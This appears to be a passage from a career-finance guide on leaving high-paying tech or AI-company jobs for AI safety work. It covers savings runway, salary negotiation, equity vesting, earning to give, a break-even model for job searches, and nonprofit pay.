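A worker whose visa depends on their employer may have only weeks after resigning to find another sponsor, however much they have saved. Before giving notice, they need a signed offer from an organisation that can sponsor them. They should ask about sponsorship before starting a long application.

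### Agree on the lowest acceptable pay

Cameron Holmes spent more than a decade building software products in finance, eventually leading a team of product managers. He had two young daughters, and his wife was supportive but not especially interested in effective altruism. Before he moved to safety work, the family agreed on a "minimum bar" for what they needed.

He studied in the evenings, took a course on AI alignment and applied for ten positions without getting an interview. His family insisted on stability, which ruled out short-term jobs and grant-funded work. In January 2025, after 18 months of exploration, he took a substantial pay cut to become a research manager in London at MATS, a programme that trains new AI safety researchers.

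Couples have good reason to agree on the figure before an offer arrives. Otherwise the partner who hasn't been reading about AI has to accept or refuse a particular job that the other already wants. The agreement should cover more than salary. The Holmes family insisted on stability, which ruled out many routes into the field that a single person could have taken.

Some households will agree on a minimum salary that is higher than any safety nonprofit pays. They can still look at safety roles inside AI companies, or cut their spending and try again later. If neither is possible, agreeing on the minimum first will at least have saved them months of applying for jobs they could not have accepted.

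### Try the work before resigning

Jen Baik left a product operations job at Google in 2025 and became a community organiser for effective altruism in San Francisco. She paid off her student loans before leaving, according to a Business Insider profile. That removed a fixed monthly cost, so she could live on less. In *A Plea to the Laid-off, from an ex-Googler* (2026), she urges people who have lost tech jobs to add a few AI safety applications to their normal search. She says this takes little extra effort.

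Reports from applicants suggest that applying for safety jobs can take a lot of time and lead to many rejections. *New talent is coming to AI safety* describes applications that were estimated to take half an hour but contained several essay questions, and one organisation that received 670 applications for a single post. Baik has had many rejections from safety organisations and has coached more than 70 people trying to enter the field. She objects to organisations advertising that they are desperate for talent, because applicants who believe it are badly disappointed. Her advice to apply alongside an ordinary job search is still sound, since rejection does much less harm when the applicant has another source of income.

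Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, is more optimistic about how quickly people can switch careers. In a May 2026 interview for the organisation, he says people have made dramatic career changes within months. He recommends taking a short course in the field, choosing a broad type of role and talking to people at the organisations that interest the applicant. He suggests asking them what to do next to be in the best position for a job there in three months. The next steps are to apply for jobs and, if time allows, do a small project to show employers. Those who get no offers can spend a year or two building a useful skill elsewhere.

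Holmes took about six times as long while he had a job and small children. Three months is a reasonable time to find out whether the work suits someone, but a poor basis for deciding how much to save.

Trying the work first is also the best way to avoid giving up a good salary for a job one turns out to dislike. Just before he left finance, Holmes helped run an internship programme, which was much like his later work at MATS and gave him confidence that the job would suit him. Engineers can build a small safety evaluation in their spare time if their contracts allow it.

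Fellowships, which are temporary training or research posts, offer a fuller trial. *How to be an AI safety research engineer* advises applying for one before considering a degree, and says the smaller ones tend to place more of their fellows in jobs. It also points mid-career people to career transition grants from Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work. Among Baik's examples of people who left Amazon and Google, one went through a fellowship and two through startup programmes.

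But a fellowship usually means leaving a permanent job for a temporary one. In-person work trials are also hard for people who need a visa to travel or have children at home. A commenter on *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026* asks whether the field unintentionally selects for people who can afford long periods of uncertainty. If it does, people leaving big tech with two years of savings are better placed than most applicants.

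### Negotiate

A small raise at a nonprofit can matter more than it would at a tech company. If the big-tech household negotiated another $500 a month in take-home pay, its monthly gap would shrink from $2,000 to $1,500 and its savings would last 80 months instead of 60. Applicants who have agreed on a minimum salary with their household should ask for the pay range before they spend days on work tests.

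They can also negotiate things that cost the employer little. Starting a few weeks later might let a recruit collect a bonus or a block of shares. Remote work might let a family move somewhere cheaper. Government employers often have fixed pay scales, so the start date may be the only thing they will negotiate.

The current employer may be flexible as well. Some companies will agree to unpaid leave, which lets an employee try a fellowship and still have a job to return to. Anyone with a repayable bonus should find out what they would owe before giving notice.

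### Staying ready to leave an AI company

80,000 Hours advises people who join frontier AI companies to be ready to quit. It tells them to avoid financial or psychological situations that would make it very hard to move to more useful work, and to keep asking themselves whether they still could. It also advises them to keep some of their money, friends and intellectual influences outside the company, and suggests that researchers might spend part of their working time with an outside safety group.

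Money held outside company stock protects employees against more than a fall in the share price. OpenAI's old exit agreements put even vested equity at risk, so staff who had sold some shares or saved from their salary were in a stronger position to refuse to sign. Friends outside the company matter too, because they can help an employee recognize when it is time to leave, and savings are only useful for leaving once the employee has decided to go.

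Employees can keep the option of leaving open by living on salary alone and selling some of their company shares whenever the rules allow. This is easiest in the first year. Later, they may have a mortgage based on their total pay and most of their wealth in company shares.

### When to leave

People who are paid in shares often plan to leave after the next vesting date. Waiting makes sense if that date is two weeks away, or if they are eleven months into a twelve-month cliff. But with regular refresher grants, the unvested balance never reaches zero, so there is always another date to wait for.

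Suppose the engineer in the big-tech household receives shares worth $15,000 after tax every three months. Each payout would cover the $2,000 monthly gap for seven and a half months. Waiting a year would bring in $60,000, enough for two and a half years, but the engineer would give up a year of safety work. That is worthwhile for a family with no savings, but not for one that already has $120,000 and could close the gap by spending less.

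It therefore helps to set the leaving date before the shares are due, preferably together with the savings target, and to tell someone else. The engineer might decide to leave after the March vesting date if the household has $126,000 by then, and in June at the latest if an acceptable offer has arrived. Someone who needs a visa can set a date to start applying, but when they leave will depend on the new sponsor.

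How much a year's delay matters depends on how soon AI becomes much more powerful. Todd describes three scenarios in the May interview. In the fastest, AI can do AI research by itself within a couple of years, and AGI may follow between 2028 and 2030. In the middle scenario, automated research arrives in the early 2030s. In the slowest, progress stalls, possibly for decades.

Todd says one reason to act as though the fastest scenario is true is that the world would be least prepared for it, so each person's work would count for more. But many people become far more useful with time. He guesses that someone with ten years in government and an influential position might help 10 or even 100 times as much as a new graduate. So he thinks most people should plan for a somewhat longer timeline than the fastest scenario. He argues for much more urgency than ten years ago, but warns against assuming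 that nothing beyond three years matters.

His reasoning offers little support for waiting for shares to vest. He thinks established people can concentrate on the short scenarios because they have less to gain from building their careers further. A senior engineer who stays another year for a vesting date will have more money but probably not much more ability to help. A junior engineer might gain useful skills by staying, but should base the leaving date on what they are learning.

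However, some of Todd's earlier advice, taken alone, is a reason to keep a high salary for as long as it lasts. In *How can an ordinary person prepare for AGI?*, Todd (2024) recommended building up significant savings because he expected human wages to collapse. In 2026 he was less worried about personal finances in the long run, saying that if humanity avoids catastrophe, society will probably be rich enough to meet people's material needs. He admits that future wages are hard to predict, so some extra savings remain prudent for anyone with children.

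*If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026) argues that safety work inside the companies is not slowing a dangerous race enough. Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped create modern AI, accepts that staff have real reasons to stay, including access to information and resources that outsiders lack. He has an interest in their leaving, since he founded LawZero, a nonprofit that is trying to build safe AI and needs researchers.

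Joe Benton made such a move when he left Anthropic's safety team in late August 2026. Two weeks later, he wrote that he would soon join METR. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) says that AI agents smarter than any living person may exist within a couple of years, and that outsiders need to be able to see what the companies are doing. He does not discuss pay or equity, but his timeline would be a strong reason not to stay another year for equity to vest, however many shares he gave up by leaving.

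In 2015, 80,000 Hours said that runway matters less to people who think it especially important to make a difference now. They could reasonably leave with nine months of savings instead of 24. Leaving with less than six months' savings is riskier, because someone who runs out of money halfway through an eight-month hiring process may have to take the first well-paid job available.

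## When staying in the higher-paid job may do more good

Even people who can afford to leave a high-paying job may do more good by staying. Their donations might pay for more safety work than they could do themselves, and if they quit, they might never find a safety job.

### Earning to give

According to 80,000 Hours' *Earning to give*, people who earn more in order to donate should avoid harmful jobs and give a large share of their salary, typically 20–50%, to effective organisations that are short of money. 80,000 Hours does not think this is usually the best way to help, and suggests it mainly to people who would excel in a high-earning career and know of no equally good direct work. Earning to give also suits people who are very unsure which problems matter most, because donors, unlike specialists, can switch causes within a year.

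80,000 Hours illustrates the case with a Google engineer earning $250,000 and a nonprofit chief executive earning $65,000. The engineer donates $125,000, almost enough to pay two such executives, and keeps the same amount to live on. The comparison leaves out tax, and it only works if good executives are waiting for funding, as 80,000 Hours acknowledges. It also depends on low nonprofit salaries. At a nonprofit that pays researchers $200,000, the same donation covers one researcher for seven and a half months.

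Someone who could donate $30,000 a year can test this more directly by asking the organisations they most admire whether they would prefer the money or a new colleague who donates nothing. Employers can answer much better after seeing the person's work, so the best time to ask is after a work test or short project.

80,000 Hours initially worried that people who planned to donate would not follow through. It says that over ten years it has seen many keep to their plans, helped by public pledges and friends who also donate.

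### Jeff Kaufman's move out of Google

Jeff Kaufman, the blogger who wrote about forgone pay, spent years earning to give and then stopped. He was a software engineer at Google. He and his wife, Julia Wise, pledged 30% of their income and often aimed for half. By December 2022 they had given about $2 million over 13 years. Roughly half went to charities recommended by GiveWell, which looks for charities that do the most good per dollar. Kaufman estimated that this half had saved about 200 lives, at about $5,000 each.

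In 2022 he left for the Nucleic Acid Observatory, which is developing a system to detect future pandemics by monitoring wastewater. The family's donations fell sharply, and the couple now expect to do most of their good through their work.

Kaufman assumed the family was drawing on savings after the move. When he checked two years after leaving Google, they were still donating half their reduced income and were $9,000 richer after inflation. He asked his employer to cut his pay by $15,000 a year, or 10%, which he considered much more efficient than taking the money and donating it. In August 2025 he increased the cut to an annual rate of $135,000, because his salary had risen and Wise's employer had stopped offering voluntary reductions.

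Donating half their income probably made the move easier for the Kaufmans. A household that already lives on half its pay can absorb a large pay cut by donating less, without changing how it lives. Regular giving is therefore a good way to prevent lifestyle inflation. It does not build savings, but the Kaufmans already had plenty. The $9,000 was 0.5% of their wealth, which implies a total of about $1.8 million. Kaufman doesn't want salary cuts to become a norm, partly because junior staff with little saved might feel pressured to accept them.

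### When the job search fails

Other people leave and don't find a job in AI safety. One person quit in 2017, spent about a year studying machine learning and applied to several organisations doing AI safety work, but was left burned out and without an offer. Dan MacKinlay's *Advice to pivot into AI safety is reasonably failure prone* (2025) describes a way to judge beforehand whether to take that risk.

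His example is Alice, a senior software engineer in her mid-thirties who takes home $180,000 a year and donates $18,000. She considers taking up to six months off to look for a safety job that pays $120,000. She thinks her work there would do as much good as donating $100,000 a year. But she would lose $60,000 in pay and stop donating $18,000, so her net gain is $22,000 a year.

Time off costs her $50,000 a year in MacKinlay's example, and she can apply for 24 jobs a year, so each application costs about $2,080. He discounts future benefits by a third each year, roughly as if the job would matter for three years. A successful application is therefore worth three times $22,000, or $66,000. The chance of success at which she breaks even is the cost of an application divided by the value of an offer:

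Break-even chance = (burn rate × discount rate) ÷ (application rate × annual gain) = ($50,000 × ⅓) ÷ (24 × $22,000) ≈ 3.2%

With that chance on each application, she has about a 32% chance of getting a job within six months. So a search can be a reasonable bet even if it fails two times out of three. A longer break makes the expected gain or loss larger but doesn't change the break-even chance.

The result depends heavily on the inputs:

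| Assumption | Break-even chance per application |
|---|---|
| MacKinlay's figures | 3.2% |
| Time off costs all her take-home pay, $180,000 a year | 11.4% |
| She values the new work at $90,000 a year | 5.8% |
| She values the new work at $200,000 a year | 0.6% |
| The job matters for about ten years | 0.9% |
| She applies while employed, at a cost of $5,000 a year | 0.3% |

MacKinlay's $50,000 looks too low. Alice would forgo $90,000 in take-home pay over six months, but the model counts only $25,000 as her cost. If she counts all the lost pay, she needs about a 74% chance of finding a job during the break. If she values the new work at less than $78,000 a year, she would be worse off even if she were certain to find a job.

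MacKinlay recognises that two other assumptions make the move look better than it is. The model treats the outcome of each application as independent, but whatever put off the first employer may well put off the next. It also assumes Alice can return to her old job if she fails, which would be optimistic during a wave of layoffs. She would probably also have forfeited her unvested equity.

The last row of the table matters most in practice because it shows how much better it is to apply before resigning. Alice could also learn something about her chances by sending a few applications. A random applicant among the 670 for a single safety post had a 0.15% chance of getting it. But a hiring manager quoted in *New talent is coming to AI safety* regularly found at least 20 candidates per round who seemed ready to advance. If Alice were one of 20 such candidates, her chance would be about 5%, which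 is above MacKinlay's threshold but below the threshold that counts all her lost pay.

### Who would have got the job otherwise

The calculation so far counts all the good Alice would do in the new job, but her counterfactual impact is only the difference between that and the good done by the person the employer would have hired instead. If she would do $100,000 worth of good a year and the runner-up $85,000, she adds $15,000, far less than the $78,000 she gives up. If the runner-up would do only $10,000 worth, she adds $90,000, which is more than she gives up.

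In the first of two ways MacKinlay thinks talent might be spread among applicants, they are fairly similar. A bigger pool raises the quality of the people hired and the people they displace by about the same amount, and a successful applicant's counterfactual impact equals the average applicant's impact, however many people apply. In his example this is too little to cover Alice's losses, so she should keep her job and donate.

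In the second case, a few applicants are vastly better than the rest. Beating many other applicants is strong evidence that Alice is one of those few, and her expected counterfactual impact grows as more people apply. A big pay cut may therefore be well worth taking.

Very uneven talent may also lead too many people to try. In one of MacKinlay's cases, the field does best with about 30,000 applicants, but individuals still have reason to join until there are more than 400,000. Each extra applicant loses little by trying, but the field loses the donations they would have made. Those pools are far larger than any that AI safety employers have reported, so the figures are best read as a warning that too many people may apply, not as an estimate of how many.

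The model assumes that employers always identify the best applicants, and it counts no value from what rejected applicants do next. That seems too harsh, since five of the 18 professionals interviewed for *New talent is coming to AI safety* had focused on building their own projects.

Some evidence suggests that talent is unevenly spread among applicants. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding*, some jobs draw hundreds of applicants, but only a small fraction have what employers want. Those few tend to get several offers, and the best candidate is often significantly better than the second-best.

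How much more impact the top candidate would have than the runner-up probably varies by role. A recruiter at one effective altruism organisation guessed that the top candidate might be twice as impactful. Another, who mostly fills operations posts, described the final choice for junior roles as pretty arbitrary. Neither can easily check, because employers rarely see how the runner-up would have done.

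### Plenty of applicants, and jobs that stay empty

Competition to enter AI safety work is fierce, which suggests that low pay may not be the main barrier. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* reports that applications to the MATS research training programme have risen about 20-fold in three years, and that getting in is now nearly as hard as getting into Harvard. *Stop Applying And Get To Work* describes about seven months of applications from March 2025 and concludes that entry-level jobs are practically impossible for entry-level people to get. It recommends that people with savings and enough self-discipline start doing useful work without waiting for an employer.

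Yet some posts stay open for months. *New talent is coming to AI safety* attributes this partly to caution, since some organisations say they would rather leave a post empty than hire the wrong person. Three organisations also struggled to judge credentials from outside the field. Five people involved in hiring described screening questions that favoured applicants who already knew the community, for example from its events. Higher salaries would not solve any of these problems.

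Money still affects who can keep trying. Three of the professionals could afford the transition themselves but knew others who could not, and seven no longer felt that continuing was sustainable.

Like the news coverage of resignations, though, this evidence misses engineers who never applied because of the salary. The candidates employers want most are also the most likely to have several offers and so be able to choose based on pay. Low salaries may hardly matter for a junior post with 20 good candidates but matter a great deal for a senior post with two. To find out, employers would need to record how many people decline offers over pay and how good the eventual hires are.

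### Whether the field needs money or people

Donating is more useful if safety organisations are short of money. When Jen Baik urged laid-off tech workers to consider the field, she put spending on AI safety at $50 million. A reader replied that Coefficient Giving's technical safety team alone had made $140 million in grants in 2025, and that total spending, including governments and AI companies, could plausibly exceed $1 billion.

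An engineer's $125,000 is less than a thousandth of that $140 million, but it could still determine whether a small group hires its next researcher. Having many donors also makes an organisation more financially secure. A group that gets 85% of its budget from one grantmaker may have to close if the grantmaker changes its mind, while a group with a hundred medium-sized donors can lose several and keep operating.

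The EA Forum post *What is the expected value of working on AI safety* estimates that an extra early-career researcher does as much good each year as a few million dollars donated to GiveWell's charities. Few engineers could donate that much, but a donation that pays for an otherwise unfunded researcher produces the same benefit, so the estimate doesn't show whether it is better to do the research or fund it. The estimate is also fragile because one of its inputs, according to a discussion of the original post, is that risk falls by 7% each time the number of safety staff doubles, and nobody has measured that directly.

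Staying in a higher-paid job and donating may do more good if good researchers are waiting for funding. Some seem to be. Another reader of Baik's post said their organisation had received many qualified candidates and had to turn good people down. However, the jobs that stay unfilled suggest that other skills are scarce at current salaries. A donor can help fund researchers, but an experienced engineer or manager might do more to ease the shortage of other skills by taking one of those jobs.

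### Paying safety staff more

If good candidates turn down nonprofits because of pay, the obvious remedy is to pay more. Most people who could earn $500,000 will refuse $50,000, and those who accept may burn out or leave. Low pay can also reduce the time staff spend working, for instance when parents cannot afford childcare.

Whether a higher salary is good value depends on how much better the best candidate is than the next best. If the best candidate is twice as useful, an organisation could pay them twice as much and still get the same value for its money. But an organisation that raises one salary usually raises others too. Giving 20 employees $50,000 more each costs $1 million a year, enough to pay five more researchers $200,000 each.

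Some effective altruists think pay should fall instead. One suggested that a British organisation could pay staff about £24,000–£30,000, similar to teachers, without losing much talent. The savings could fund more hires. This assumes the replacements would be nearly as good, but the organisation's recruiter said the gap between its top two candidates was often large. Others in the discussion warned that if sacrifice became the norm, less committed people would do far less of the work.

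Nonprofits cannot match equity in a successful AI company, but they only need to offer enough for a candidate's household to manage on. Raises make the most sense for senior or specialist posts where the second-choice candidate is much weaker. For a junior post with 20 qualified applicants, a raise would mostly go to people who would have taken the job anyway.

Transition grants are cheaper than permanent raises. *A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent* recommends headhunting people with strong records, inviting them to a short workshop, guiding their applications and offering grants to those who decide to switch. A grant pays for the search, and a well-paid professional who is offered one also learns that the field wants them. But it doesn't change the long-term pay gap, and one person who made the transition found these grants hard to navigate from outside. MacKinlay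 advises applicants to treat a refusal as information too, and not to quit their jobs if a major funder turns them down.

The blog Cold Takes has long advised people whose only offer is a mediocre fit to wait for a better offer and keep building skills outside AI.

### Giving away AI company shares

Staff at frontier AI companies may be able to donate far more than other engineers. In January, Fortune (2026) reported that all seven Anthropic co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. At the time, Forbes estimated each co-founder's fortune at about $3.7 billion, which would make the pledges worth about $21 billion in total. The company's value has since risen several-fold. Other employees say they will give away billions, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* Some of that money could go through Coefficient Giving,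 which has an AI safety fund open to outside donors.

At the listing price, 32 employees with average awards could match Coefficient Giving's 2025 technical safety grants by donating a tenth of the gross value. If much of this money reaches AI safety, it will weaken the case for staying at an ordinary tech company to donate, because the field would have more money and suitable people would be harder to find.

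But pledges may take decades to become grants, and donors may choose other causes. Fortune reported in August that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, connected the co-founders' pledge to the danger of extreme wealth concentration, which does not commit them to funding AI safety. Few people under 40 have given away millions after a sudden windfall. Safety groups that relied on Anthropic shares would also lose income if the price fell, and might hesitate to criticise the company.

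High pay can also help people take risks later. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety*, by a researcher about to join a frontier company's safety team, notes that the money extends financial runway and makes riskier career paths possible. A commenter replied that the main reason to take such a job is money and status, and that it would be better to admit it.

The most serious objection is that the job itself may do harm. The same researcher accepts that each company trying to build AGI may be bringing a dangerous future closer, and that a company may use its safety research mainly for publicity. 80,000 Hours does not recommend harmful jobs even when the donations seem to outweigh the damage. Its example is Sam Bankman-Fried, whom it had once featured on its page about earning to give. He founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX with that stated aim, but FTX collapsed and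 billions of dollars of customers' money went missing.

Employees sometimes argue that if they left, the company would hire someone else. If so, their work does less harm, but any safety work they do there also adds less for the same reason. A replacement probably wouldn't make the same donations, though, so the case for staying to donate is strongest for people who are easy to replace and give away a large part of their pay. It is weakest for an exceptional capabilities researcher, whose work may speed up dangerous systems in ways that no donation could reliably undo.
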